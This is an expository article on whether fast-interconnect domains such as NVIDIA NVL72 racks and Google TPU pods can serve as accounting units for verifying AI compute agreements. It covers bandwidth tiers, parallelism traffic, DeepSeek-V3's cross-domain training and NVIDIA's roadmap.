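# Rack-scale systems and TPU pods as units for counting AI compute

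## What a fast-interconnect domain is and what an accounting unit must do

Companies train and run large AI models on many chips at once, and chip makers now sell those chips in groups with a very fast internal network. NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, sells a rack of 72 processors called the NVL72. Google designs its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and installs them in pods of thousands. Engineers call such a group a scale-up domain, or domain for short. It is the set of chips on the fastest network, and each chip in it can reach the memory of the others at very high speed. A rack-scale system is a product whose whole domain is one rack or a few racks.

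States that agreed to limit AI development, or only to tell each other how much computing power they held, would need something to count, such as chips, fast-interconnect domains, data-centre networks or whole buildings. Much of the concern behind such an agreement is about training, the long computation that sets a model's internal numbers from data. A domain's value as a unit therefore depends largely on whether a single training run can extend beyond it. If it can't, an inspector who counts domains and looks inside them also learns how large a run can be. If developers can join domains freely, the inspector learns little beyond how the chips are arranged.

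### Chips, operations and number formats

An accelerator is a processor built for AI arithmetic, such as an NVIDIA GPU (graphics processing unit) or a Google TPU. Counting accelerators requires a convention because one package can contain several dies, the separate pieces of silicon. NVIDIA's two latest generations, Blackwell and Rubin, each put two large dies in a package. In 2025 the company announced that it would name its racks by the number of dies, which would have made the 72-package Rubin rack an "NVL144". In 2026 it was still using "NVL72", according to the supercomputing specialist Lockwood.

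A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of numbers that can have fractional parts. FLOP measures work, and FLOP/s measures speed. A petaFLOP/s (PFLOP/s) is 10¹⁵ operations per second, and an exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸. A chip that sustains 4 PFLOP/s for a day does about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

A chip can do far more operations per second when each number takes up fewer bits, but shorter numbers are less precise. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values and a 4-bit number only 16. NVIDIA rates one Rubin GPU at 4 PFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 with 8-bit numbers and 35 with 4-bit numbers. It also advertises 50 PFLOP/s for running trained models, 12.5 times the 16-bit figure. That figure is "sparse", meaning that it counts operations the chip can skip because some of the numbers are zero. The other three are "dense" and don't count skipped operations.

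Comparing products across number formats therefore gives badly wrong results. Google claims 121 exaFLOP/s for its largest pod of TPU 8t chips, a 4-bit figure according to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*. Dividing that figure by the Rubin rack's dense 4-bit speed makes the pod equal to 48 racks, while dividing it by the rack's 16-bit speed makes the pod equal to 420.

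Analysts often convert everything into H100-equivalents, multiples of NVIDIA's H100 chip from 2022. *AI Chip Sales*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, does this by comparing chips' peak dense 8-bit operations. The choice of 8 bits affects the result. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, lists the later version of Blackwell at 15, 5 and 2.5 PFLOP/s in dense 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. A Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as that chip in 8-bit work, 2.3 times in 4-bit work and 1.6 times in 16-bit work. For price comparisons, Epoch AI instead multiplies speed by the number of bits, which makes Rubin's 4-bit and 8-bit figures equal, but its 16-bit figure is still less than half as large. Totals for training runs have the same ambiguity, since Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that the organisation does not adjust for precision when it adds up a model's training FLOP. An agreement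 that set a limit in FLOP or H100-equivalents would have to specify the number format before the next generation of chips arrived.

### Three networks

A large AI installation uses three kinds of network. The scale-up network runs inside a domain. The scale-out fabric joins many domains within a data centre, usually over InfiniBand or Ethernet, and according to NVIDIA it can span hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Scale-across links run between buildings or campuses. Google engineers Siman-Tov and Singh (2026), in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric*, write that these links are needed because training now takes more power and space than a single data centre has.

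Bandwidth figures are easy to misread because makers usually give scale-up speeds in bytes per second, adding both directions together, but network speeds in bits per second in one direction only. A byte is eight bits. The table compares NVIDIA's current racks on the same basis. GB200 is the earlier Blackwell version and GB300 is the later one.

| Layer | Rack | One-way, TB/s | One-way, Tb/s | Two-way, TB/s | Two-way, Tb/s |
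|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up | GB200, GB300 | 0.9 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 14.4 |
| Scale-up | Vera Rubin | 1.5 | 12 | 3 | 24 |
| Scale-out | GB200 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Scale-out | GB300 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Scale-out | Vera Rubin | 0.225 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 3.6 |
| Scale-across | any | shared by the site | – | – | – |

*Bandwidth per chip. TB/s is terabytes per second, Tb/s terabits per second.*

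The bandwidth available to each chip falls by a factor of 18 at the edge of a GB200 rack. The GB300 rack kept the same internal network, but the server maker Supermicro (2026) advertises an external network twice as fast, at 800 Gb/s, so the factor there is 9. Dividing the advertised internal 1.8 TB/s by the advertised external 800 Gb/s wrongly gives 18 for the GB300 as well, because the first figure counts both directions and the second counts only one. Tom's Hardware made a different unit error when it printed the capacity of Google's new data-centre fabric as 47 petabytes per second where Siman-Tov and Singh had written petabits, overstating it eightfold.

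Bandwidth now drops by a factor of about 7 outside the Rubin rack. NVIDIA had first planned 3.6 TB/s per GPU inside the rack and 1.6 Tb/s outside it, which would have kept the factor at 9. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026), the company cut the listed internal speed to 3 TB/s in September 2026 without announcing it, and raised the external speed by 12.5% in most configurations without giving a reason. The increase equals one GPU's share of a separate 800 Gb/s network processor in each tray, so the new total may include capacity that training traffic would not normally use. In that case, the factor for training traffic is closer to 7.5.

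Google's gap has probably narrowed as well. According to Google Cloud, the TPU 8t has twice the scale-up bandwidth of its predecessor and up to four times the scale-out bandwidth, which would halve the ratio between them. Bandwidth still drops steeply at the edge of a domain, but the drop has become smaller with each recent product.

Scale-across links have no comparable per-chip figure, because operators size them for a whole site and all the chips there share them. The layers also differ in delay, which grows with distance. Some kinds of traffic between chips are much more sensitive to delay than others.

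### Three meanings of "pod"

Vendors use the word "pod" differently, which complicates counting. At Google a pod is one scale-up domain, and the largest, the superpod, has 9,600 TPU 8t chips. Huawei uses "SuperPoD" in a similar sense. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin POD, however, is a set of 40 racks with 1,152 GPUs. The GPUs are in 16 NVL72 racks, each a separate domain, and the other racks hold storage, networking and other processors. NVIDIA also plans a system called NVL1152, which would put the same number of GPUs in a single domain.

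In proposals for verifying AI agreements, "pod" means almost the opposite of Google's "superpod". It is a small group of chips whose links to the outside are deliberately kept slow by the operator, so that the group can do permitted work but cannot easily join a large training run. "Bandwidth-limited pod" is a clearer name. A treaty that said only "pod" could refer to 9,600 chips joined by the fastest links available, or to a handful of chips with very little bandwidth to the outside.

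### What nuclear inspectors count in

Nuclear safeguards, the checks on whether states divert nuclear material to weapons, have a well-developed accounting unit called the material balance area. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Safeguards Glossary defines it as an area, inside or outside a facility, where it is possible to determine the quantity of nuclear material in each transfer in or out, and the physical inventory when necessary. The operator takes the opening inventory, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with the physical inventory at the end of the period. Any difference is "material unaccounted for". Plants that process powders or liquids always have some, because measurements have errors. Where the material stays in separate items, such as the fuel assemblies of most reactors, the difference should be zero, and the agency treats anything else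 as a problem to investigate. The agency sizes each area according to how accurately the material balance can be established, takes advantage of places where containment and surveillance (such as seals and cameras) help to track the flow, and may merge several areas into one. If a state asks, the agency may also draw a special area around a commercially sensitive process.

Chips are discrete items, so a ledger of accelerators ought to balance exactly. Compute differs from nuclear material in that the connections between items matter. None of the agency's criteria requires a material balance area to hold a bomb's worth of material or to correspond to any physical limit. They don't need to, because kilograms add up wherever they are. But a thousand accelerators on one fast network can do things that a thousand scattered ones cannot. An accounting unit for compute is the bounded thing whose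 contents a state declares and others count and compare over time. It needs the virtues of a material balance area, and it must also reflect how the chips are connected.

### Four tests for a unit of compute

An accounting unit must also match what a developer can combine in one training run. Suppose an agreement capped the number of chips in each domain, and a developer then linked twenty domains for a single run. Every declaration would be true, but the cap would not have limited the size of the run. Counting by building can cause the opposite error. A building may contain chips on separate networks that never work on the same job, and its total would then overstate the largest run possible there.

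Inspectors must also be able to count the unit, which requires a rule for where one ends and the next begins. Racks are an unreliable unit because the number of domains per rack varies. One NVIDIA rack design can hold up to 256 Rubin GPUs in eight-GPU servers, each a separate domain, for up to 32 domains in one rack. The company's planned NVL576 spreads one domain over eight racks.

A unit must also stay stable over time so that declarations made a few years apart are comparable. A ledger that records only "one NVL72" does not meet this requirement. NVIDIA rates a GB200 rack at 720 PFLOP/s in dense 4-bit arithmetic and the Vera Rubin rack, also called NVL72, at 2,520. The standard size will not stay at 72 either, since the company's published plans include domains of 144, 576 and 1,152 GPUs. A declaration would have to list the chips in each domain and their type, and it would then rely largely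 on the chip as its unit.

Finally, nobody should be able to change the unit unnoticed. An operator might move chips, add cables, or regroup chips with no visible work, as Google can in its pods by using software to control the optical switches. Ordinary maintenance makes detection harder. Staff can replace the switch trays of a Vera Rubin rack while it keeps running, so signs that someone has worked on the rack are weak evidence that the unit has changed, and a seal that prevented such work would also prevent routine maintenance.

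These requirements conflict. A single chip is easy to count and its type does not change, but the number of chips in a country gives only an upper bound on the country's largest run. A campus comes closer to what a developer might combine, but it is under construction for years and its contents change every week.

### One machine, according to whom?

Manufacturers disagree on how large a single computer is. NVIDIA says the Vera Rubin NVL72 acts as "one giant GPU". The Global Times (2026) writes, in its own words rather than Huawei's, that the linked nodes of Huawei's latest SuperPoD "operate as a single logical computer". At Google, Siman-Tov and Singh describe a "campus-as-a-computer" philosophy and write that their three network layers "operate as one unified compute domain", using "domain" for something much larger than a pod. Google Cloud claims that its software can now scale to more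 than a million TPUs in a single training cluster.

Much of this is sales language, and a company may use whichever version suits the product. In the same article, NVIDIA treats "the data center, not a single GPU server, as the unit of compute" and then presents the rack as a coherent machine within a larger installation. An inspector cannot rely on such language to decide where an accounting unit begins and ends.

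NVIDIA's technical explanation for having two networks is better evidence. It says that scale-out fabrics are critical for large data-parallel training, in which many copies of a model learn from different data at once, and that the scale-up domain handles most of the traffic that is sensitive to delay. On that account, the domain is one machine for the most demanding communication, but a large training run still uses many such machines together. How much the slower network outside the rack slows that run depends on how the developer divides the work.

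## How a training run uses the fast domain and the wider network

A training run repeats one step many thousands of times. The chips pass a batch of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, forward through the model's layers to predict each next token. They then work backward through the layers to calculate how a small change in each of the model's internal numbers, its parameters, would have improved the predictions. The result is the gradient, a list with one entry for every parameter. The chips use it to adjust the parameters, then take the next batch.

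Large models don't fit on one chip. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper from NVIDIA, gives the memory needed to train Llama-405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. The parameters take about 810 GB and the gradients 1,620 GB. The optimiser, which uses the gradients to adjust the parameters, stores another 4,860 GB, and intermediate results bring the total to nearly 13 TB. A GB200 rack has 13.4 TB of shared memory, according to NVIDIA, so one copy of this model roughly fills it. Developers therefore have to divide the work among chips just to fit the model in memory, even before they try to speed up training, and the traffic on each network depends on how they divide it.

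### Four ways to divide the work

Under data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and work on different parts of the batch. To keep the copies' parameters identical, the groups add up their gradients once a step in an operation called an all-reduce, which gives every group the sum.

Pipeline parallelism divides a model's layers, in order, among groups of chips. Each group passes its results to the next, which later sends back the gradients for those results. Little data moves between groups, but the later groups must wait for their first inputs. Developers shorten the wait by splitting each batch into small pieces and sending them through one after another.

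Tensor parallelism splits the large matrices inside a layer across chips. Each chip computes only part of the layer's output, and the chips must combine the parts before the next layer can start. This happens at nearly every layer, in both the forward and backward passes.

Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Its experts sit on different chips, so each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. The NVIDIA engineers count 58 mixture-of-experts layers in DeepSeek-V3, which makes 116 exchanges in the forward pass, two per layer, and another 116 in the backward pass. In each exchange,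 every chip in the group sends data to every other chip.

Large runs combine several of these methods, and runs on long texts may also split the text across chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how much data each method moves.

| Method | What the chips send | When | Numbers sent per step, all chips together |
|---|---|---|---|
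| Data | gradients | once a step | 2P(N − 1) |
| Pipeline | results between stages | at each stage boundary | 2bd(N − 1) |
| Expert | tokens to and from experts | at each expert layer | 2bd(L − 1)(N − 1)/N |
| Tensor | parts of a layer's output | at each layer | about 8bL√(dfN) |

*P is the number of parameters, N the number of parts, b the tokens in the batch, d the length of the list of numbers that represents one token, f the inner width of a layer and L the number of layers. The expert row allows one expert per token.*

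Gradient traffic is the only kind that does not depend on the batch size, b. Doubling the batch doubles the other traffic but leaves the gradient exchange the same size, and the chips compute for twice as long between exchanges.

### The gradient exchange

Suppose N copies of a model have to add up their gradients, each of size S. In an efficient all-reduce, each copy sums one Nth of the gradient. It receives that part from the other N − 1 copies, then receives the finished sums for the rest. Each copy takes in 2S(N − 1)/N, which approaches 2S as N grows. If B is the one-way bandwidth between each copy and the rest of the network, the exchange takes about 2S/B. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that switches able to do the additions themselves can roughly halve the load on the chips.

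For a model with 671 billion parameters and 16-bit gradients, the gradient size S is about 1.34 TB. If each 72-GPU rack holds one copy of the model and every GPU has a 400 Gb/s external link, as in a GB200 rack, the rack's external bandwidth B is 3.6 TB/s and the exchange takes about 0.75 seconds. That is short compared with a 10-second step, and part of it can overlap with the backward pass. Gradients stored in 32 bits, the size NVIDIA's memory count allows, would take 1.5 seconds. The 800 Gb/s links of a GB300 rack would cut the 16-bit case to 0.37 seconds. A rack with only 100 Gb/s shared by all 72 GPUs would need about 215 seconds, and the run would go at less than a twentieth of its normal speed.

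Adding domains to a data-parallel run does not make each exchange much longer if the fabric gives every rack its full bandwidth. Two copies need S/B, and a thousand copies need almost exactly 2S/B.

Adding racks shortens each training step unless the batch grows too. NVIDIA reported in June 2026 that a GB300 GPU processes 6,338 tokens a second when training DeepSeek-V3. At that rate, a rack processes about 4.6 million tokens in a 10-second step, and each additional rack needs another 4.6 million to stay busy for as long. Beyond the critical batch size, additional tokens improve the gradient very little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph usually assume a batch of 4 million tokens for the whole run. Ten GB300 racks would process that in 0.9 seconds, and an exchange of 0.37 seconds would no longer be negligible.

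Developers can respond by making each copy larger instead of adding copies. A copy spread over 1,024 GPUs with 400 Gb/s each has 51 TB/s of external bandwidth, and its gradient exchange takes about 0.05 seconds. But some of the traffic inside that copy must also cross between domains.

### Which traffic belongs inside the domain

Expert traffic is the hardest to move outside the fast domain. According to the NVIDIA engineers, the amount one chip sends in each exchange is roughly its number of tokens, times the number of experts per token, times the length of the list of numbers representing each token, minus the small share that stays on the chip. DeepSeek-V3 uses eight routed experts per token and represents each token with 7,168 numbers. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that DeepSeek sends tokens to the experts in 8-bit form and returns the results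 in 16-bit form. If the backward pass uses the same formats and 64 GPUs share the experts, each token causes about 19.6 MB of traffic over the whole training step.

At 6,338 tokens a second, expert traffic comes to about 125 GB/s in each direction for every GPU. The fast network inside a GB300 rack has 900 GB/s per GPU, so this traffic would take up about 14% of it. The link out of the rack has only 100 GB/s per GPU, so the GPUs could not train at this speed if all the expert traffic had to leave the rack, unless the traffic were reduced.

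The table applies the same estimate to one 10-second step of DeepSeek-V3 on GB300 racks. The times assume fully used links, so real times would be longer.

| Traffic | Sent per GPU | At 900 GB/s (inside the rack) | At 800 Gb/s per GPU | At 400 Gb/s per GPU | At 100 Gb/s per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, one copy per rack | 37 GB | 0.04 s | 0.37 s | 0.75 s | 215 s |
| Experts, 64 GPUs | 1,245 GB | 1.4 s | 12.5 s | 25 s | 2 hours |
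| Pipeline, two racks | 1.8 GB | 0.002 s | 0.02 s | 0.04 s | 10.5 s |

Tensor parallelism gives a similar result. If each chip holds a square block of a layer's matrix, doubling the block's side quadruples the arithmetic per token but only doubles the data to exchange, so communication takes less time relative to arithmetic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that the two times are equal when the side is 4C/(3B), where C is the chip's speed in multiply-and-add operations per second and B is its one-way bandwidth in numbers per second. To keep a GB300 GPU busy at its full 16-bit speed, the side must be at least 3,700 inside the rack and 33,000 outside it. DeepSeek-V3's matrices are only 7,168 wide on one side. A developer could split them across chips within a rack, but across racks even an undivided matrix would be too narrow to keep the chips busy.

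The pipeline row shows that slow external links may not be enough to separate racks. Two racks in a pipeline hold a single copy of the model, so they have no gradients to add up between them. At 100 Gb/s per rack the pipeline would run at close to full speed, while two separate copies on the same racks would spend 107 seconds on every gradient exchange. With the same links, a pipeline of three or more racks would do slightly less work than one rack alone, unless the developer compressed the data. This is because each rack in the middle has to send results forward and gradients back over the same link.

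### How DeepSeek-V3 crossed the edge of its domains

DeepSeek trained its model with expert traffic running between domains, although the estimates above suggest developers should avoid this. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the run used 2,048 H800 GPUs in servers of eight, connected by InfiniBand. Each server was one domain, so the run used 256 domains.

The H800 is a version of the H100 whose internal links NVIDIA slowed to comply with regulations. Zhao and colleagues put its one-way bandwidth at 200 GB/s inside the server, about four times the 50 GB/s on the network outside. Because the fast network offered so little advantage, DeepSeek's engineers avoided tensor parallelism in training. They divided the layers into a pipeline of 16 stages and spread the experts of each layer over 64 GPUs in eight servers. The full pipeline uses 1,024 GPUs, half the cluster.

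DeepSeek's engineers then changed the model to suit the network. Each layer has 256 routed experts, four on each GPU and 32 on each server. The router chooses eight experts for each token, and without restrictions these could be on eight different servers. The engineers limited the choice so that they are on at most four. Because a token crosses InfiniBand once for each server, the limit halves the worst-case traffic on this slower network. The GPU that receives the token then forwards it over the server's fast internal links to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts.

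Even so, expert traffic between servers took about as long as the computation itself. The engineers overlapped most of that time with computation by running two pieces of the batch at once, so the GPUs computed on one while data for the other was in transit. The technical report describes the overlap as nearly complete. It left less of each chip for computation, since each GPU set aside up to 20 of its processing blocks to handle messages. In their own DeepSeek-V3 benchmark, the NVIDIA engineers found that setting aside 20 blocks made the main matrix calculations about 20% less efficient.

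If an inspector had assumed that a training run could not extend beyond one domain, the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 would have been too low by a factor of 256. Slowing the links inside the servers did not prevent the run, but it influenced how the engineers designed the model.

### What the larger domain changed

DeepSeek-V3's mapping is now outdated, because a 64-GPU group that once needed eight servers can stay on the fast network of one 72-GPU rack. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that, with ordinary software, sending tokens to experts took 1,265 microseconds when the experts were spread over eight H100s in one server and 5,774 when they were spread over 16 H100s in two servers. On a GB200 rack, the same change raised the time from 735 microseconds to 743. At 64 GPUs, the rack was about ten times as fast as the H100 servers with ordinary software,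 and about seven times as fast with a program written to reduce traffic between servers.

The effect on a whole training run is much smaller. Before any tuning, the engineers put expert traffic at around 20% of training time when 64 GPUs share the experts inside a GB200 rack, and at 40 to 60% when they are H100s in separate servers. Better message-handling software cut the H100 figure to 30 to 40%. Overlapping communication with computation, much as DeepSeek had done, reduced the time GPUs spent waiting to less than 5%. Good software can therefore make up for most of the disadvantage of a small domain, but the processing blocks that handle the messages are still unavailable for training.

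Routing limits would help on current chips too. If a developer used eight-GPU servers with chips as fast as the GB300, unrestricted routing over 64 GPUs would send about 111 GB/s out of the server for each GPU. DeepSeek's limit of four servers per token would reduce that to at most 63 GB/s, which an 800 Gb/s (100 GB/s) link can carry.

MLPerf Training, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a fixed quality. It is a less direct guide to the value of a large domain, because customers moved to racks and to faster chips at the same time. NVIDIA reports that training Llama 3.1 405B took 269 minutes on 512 GPUs of the H100's generation and 121 minutes on 512 GPUs in GB200 racks, which were therefore 2.2 times as fast. NVIDIA also reports that eight GB200 GPUs fine-tuned Llama 2 70B 2.5 times as fast as eight H100s. Domain size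 can't explain that second gain, because eight GPUs fit inside one domain on either system. The two jobs differ too much to subtract one gain from the other, but the faster chip alone may account for the whole improvement at 512 GPUs. In the benchmark's next round, NVIDIA reported that the GB300 rack was more than four times as fast as the H100 generation on Llama 3.1 405B, and credited improvements in the chip.

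The cloud company Lambda gives a closer comparison in *MLPerf Training v5.1*. A GB300 rack fine-tunes Llama 2 70B 1.6 times as fast as the best earlier system of 64 B200s (Blackwell chips in eight-GPU servers) and 1.27 times as fast as the best GB200 rack. These ratios imply that the GB200 rack is about 1.26 times as fast as the 64 B200s, which are chips of the same generation. If the rack used all 72 of its GPUs, the gain per GPU was around 12%, and some of that may be due to power or software. The result probably understates how much a large domain helps a mixture-of-experts model. This kind of fine-tuning changes only a small set of added parameters, and Llama 2 70B has no experts, so it has none of the traffic that slows most when it leaves the domain.

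### Joining many racks

The newest MLPerf round includes DeepSeek-V3 itself, and participants describe their results in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026). CoreWeave, a cloud company, trained the model to the benchmark's target in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GB300 GPUs, 3.09 minutes on 4,096 and 2.02 minutes on 8,192. The largest run needed at least 114 racks. CoreWeave's description of this as "near-linear scaling" is generous, since four times the GPUs gave 2.7 times the speed and the last doubling was only 76% efficient. Cisco reports 76 to 80% efficiency for each doubling on eight-GPU servers in the same document. Some of the loss probably comes from the network, but a larger batch also takes more tokens to reach the same quality.

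Batch size has a large effect in another result from that round. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) trained Llama 3.1 405B to the target on a single GB300 rack in 475 minutes. CoreWeave did it in 9.77 minutes with 4,096 GPUs, a 49-fold speed-up with 57 times as many GPUs. Those two times suggest that the slower network between racks delayed training very little. CoreWeave's advantage shrank to about five times when HPE reduced the batch size and shortened the warm-up period at the start of training, which cut its single rack's time to 50 minutes. The comparison is rough because HPE's faster result came from a division of the benchmark with looser rules. Still, a small system can learn more from each token by using smaller batches, while a very large one must use big batches to keep its chips busy. That disadvantage would remain even if all 4,096 GPUs shared one fast network.

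Outside benchmarks, chips work for months on much larger batches of computation, and the theoretical limits are far off. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs to find the size at which chips fall below 80% of the efficiency that a single GPU can sustain. For H100s in eight-GPU servers joined by InfiniBand, they estimated this limit at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for ordinary models and 7 × 10²⁸ for mixture-of-experts models. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would keep at least 2.6 million H100s, spread over more than 300,000 domains, busy for three months at their full 16-bit speed. When they gave every GPU in the cluster the bandwidth of the server's internal network, the limits rose to 4 × 10²⁹ and 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. In this model, removing the drop in bandwidth between domains lets an efficient run grow by a factor of 10 to 20.

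These figures depend heavily on the assumed batch size, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph let grow slowly as models improve. With the fastest growth other researchers have reported, the limit for ordinary models rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, a result Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. Other simplifications understate the burden of sending data beyond the fast domain. The simulation ignores chip failures. It also sends each token to one expert, which leaves out most of the traffic that DeepSeek-V3 generates between servers. The simulation dates from 2024 and does not cover 72-GPU racks.

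The 80% threshold measures waste, which a developer can choose to tolerate. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect that when bandwidth is the bottleneck, efficiency typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Under the cube-root rule, a cluster eight times as large runs at half the efficiency and still does four times the work. Only delay sets a hard limit, which they place at around 2 × 10³¹ FLOP for a three-month run. Below that limit, a developer who cares more about a run's size than its cost can keep joining domains after it stops being economical. An agreement that relied on the domain's edge to limit training would therefore depend on how much that developer could spend.

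## NVLink racks and other rack-scale systems

NVIDIA builds its domains with NVLink, its own connection between GPUs. In the H100 generation, NVLink connected only the eight GPUs within a server. In 2024 the company extended it across a whole rack, and it has published plans to extend it across eight racks. Amazon, AMD and Huawei have their own designs, which fill anything from one rack to more than two hundred. An inspector would like each rack to be one domain, because racks are the easiest thing in a data centre to count. Whether a rack is one domain depends on the product and sometimes on its software settings.

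### Inside an NVL72

The first NVL72, the GB200 version, is a cabinet about 60 cm wide and 2.2 m tall. Slides from Hot Chips (2025), a chip design conference, show ten compute trays, then nine switch trays, then eight more compute trays. Each compute tray is a server with four GPUs and two CPUs. Each switch tray holds two NVLink switch chips, according to Data Center Dynamics.

Every GPU has 18 NVLink connections, one to each of the 18 switch chips, so data travels between any two GPUs through a single switch. Each connection carries 100 GB/s, counting both directions, which gives each GPU 1.8 TB/s and the rack's 72 GPUs about 130 TB/s in total. Each connection uses four copper cables, so the rack has 72 × 18 × 4 = 5,184 cables, close to the 5,000 that NVIDIA advertises.

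The cables form a "spine" at the back of the rack, and the trays plug into it. The cables total about two miles, an average of little more than 60 cm each. Copper can't carry signals this fast much farther than a metre or two, so NVIDIA packed the GPUs tightly and limited the NVLink domain to a single rack.

Each GPU connects to every switch tray, so losing one of the nine trays cuts bandwidth across the domain by a ninth without disconnecting any GPU. NVIDIA says that its newer Vera Rubin rack, which also has 18 compute trays and nine switch trays, keeps running with several switch trays unavailable. An inspector who found two missing could still count the rack as a 72-GPU domain.

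In the Vera Rubin rack, the front of each compute tray holds eight adapters for the slower network, two per GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes how they connect the rack to others over Ethernet or InfiniBand. For the network inside the rack, NVIDIA advertised a total of 260 TB/s in March 2026. In September it began listing a lower speed of 3 TB/s per GPU, which makes the total 216 TB/s.

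An NVL72 is hard to hide or move casually. The GB200 version weighs 1.36 tonnes and draws 120 kW, according to TechRadar. SemiAnalysis puts the power at 123.6 kW, including conversion losses. NVIDIA says the Vera Rubin rack weighs roughly 4,000 pounds, or 1.8 tonnes.

Power limits have also affected how many racks a domain fills. TechRadar noted that many data centres can supply no more than 60 kW to a rack, half of what a GB200 NVL72 needs. NVIDIA offered the GB200 with 36 GPUs in one rack, 72 GPUs in one rack, or 72 GPUs across two racks. SemiAnalysis explains that in the two-rack version, cables run from the switch trays to the neighbouring rack. Two racks with 36 GPUs each could thus be one domain or two, depending on whether those cables connect them.

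### Splitting a rack in software

A rack can also function as several domains. According to NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management*, all 72 GPUs start out in a single NVLink partition, a group of GPUs that can communicate with each other over NVLink. An administrator can create more partitions, for example to keep two customers' jobs apart. GPUs in different partitions must communicate over the slower network outside NVLink, even if they are in adjacent trays.

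Administrators can partition a rack without moving any cables. NVIDIA's partition guide includes commands for creating and deleting partitions and for adding or removing GPUs. Administrators can type these directly on the NVLink switch or have other software issue them. An operator could make a rack behave like nine eight-GPU servers and later turn it back into one domain of 72.

The programs that assign jobs to machines have to know where the partitions are. Slurm, a widely used one, now treats each NVLink partition as a block. NVIDIA warns that a 16-GPU job spread over the wrong servers can behave very differently from the same job inside one partition. (Slurm also uses "partition" for a queue of jobs, so two racks can share a Slurm partition while their GPUs are in separate NVLink partitions.)

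In the same series of technical articles, NVIDIA writes that performance "drops sharply" when work crosses a domain boundary. The warning is fair for a job that fits in one rack. But a run that needs thousands of GPUs has to cross the boundary anyway, and its developer can choose which traffic crosses it, as DeepSeek's engineers did.

The largest domain that the installed hardware can form is a more stable accounting unit than the current partition, which may be different an hour later. An operator that splits its racks might reasonably object to declaring a larger domain than it currently uses, but a single command could make a declaration of the current partition false.

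### From eight GPUs to 1,152

According to NVIDIA's documentation, the eight-GPU boards of the H100 generation can't connect to each other by NVLink. NVIDIA notes in an article on scheduling that the part of a job that communicated entirely over NVLink could be no larger than one server. The GB200 rack made the NVLink domain nine times as large in a single generation.

The size then stayed at 72 GPUs per rack. NVIDIA shipped the GB200 NVL72 in 2024, the GB300 NVL72 in 2025 and the Vera Rubin NVL72 in the second half of 2026. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reported that Vera Rubin racks were running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud by November. MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC* cites NVIDIA executive Ian Buck for a production rate of more than 1,000 racks a month, which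 would be more than 72,000 GPUs.

Eight-GPU domains are also still available. The server maker ASUS (2026) offers the Rubin chip both in NVL72 racks and in eight-GPU servers, so the same chip comes in domains that differ in size by a factor of nine.

In March 2026 NVIDIA announced larger domains for Rubin Ultra, a more powerful version of the Rubin chip. The NVL576 would join eight racks of 72 GPUs through two layers of NVLink. Copper would connect the GPUs in each rack to that rack's switches, as it does now, and optical links would connect the racks. NVIDIA has built a working prototype, Polyphe, which uses the older GB200 hardware, according to The Decoder.

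In a photograph of an NVL576 prototype, the Japanese technology writer Yusuke Ohara counts what look like 16 optical cables running from each switch tray to a separate rack beside the eight (Ohara 2026, *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra開発中止の真相*). He adds that the number of links can't be worked out from the picture, because a cable may hold many fibres. That number matters for deciding whether the NVL576 is a single domain. If the optical layer has as much bandwidth as the copper, the system is one domain of 576. If it has much less, bandwidth still drops at the edge of every rack, and calling the whole system one domain is partly a matter of taste.

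The second new design is a different rack, called Kyber, which holds 144 GPUs. Lockwood, who examined the model on display in March 2026, counted two chassis with 18 vertical trays each and four GPUs per tray. The trays plug into a large circuit board, the midplane, and the switches sit behind it, so Kyber needs no cable spine. Eight Kyber racks joined by optical links would make the NVL1152, which NVIDIA associates with Feynman, the generation after Rubin. SemiAnalysis (2026) describes the NVL576 and NVL1152 as the first NVIDIA systems with optics built into the scale-up network.

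Once fibre carries NVLink between racks, a domain no longer has to end at the rack. Its size is then limited by cost, power and the number of switch ports, and NVIDIA can raise these limits from one generation to the next.

### Dies, packages and names that changed meaning

In 2025, NVIDIA planned to count dies instead of packages in its rack names. Its article on that year's Open Compute Project summit now opens with an editor's note about "a branding change from Vera Rubin NVL144 to Vera Rubin NVL72". The rack is the same under both names, with 144 dies in 72 packages.

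Further down, the same article still lists a planned Kyber rack with 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs. heise's *Kyber Rack* (2026) explains that this number came from 144 packages with four compute dies each. NVIDIA therefore counts packages for one rack and dies for another in the same article, and only the package count has a note.

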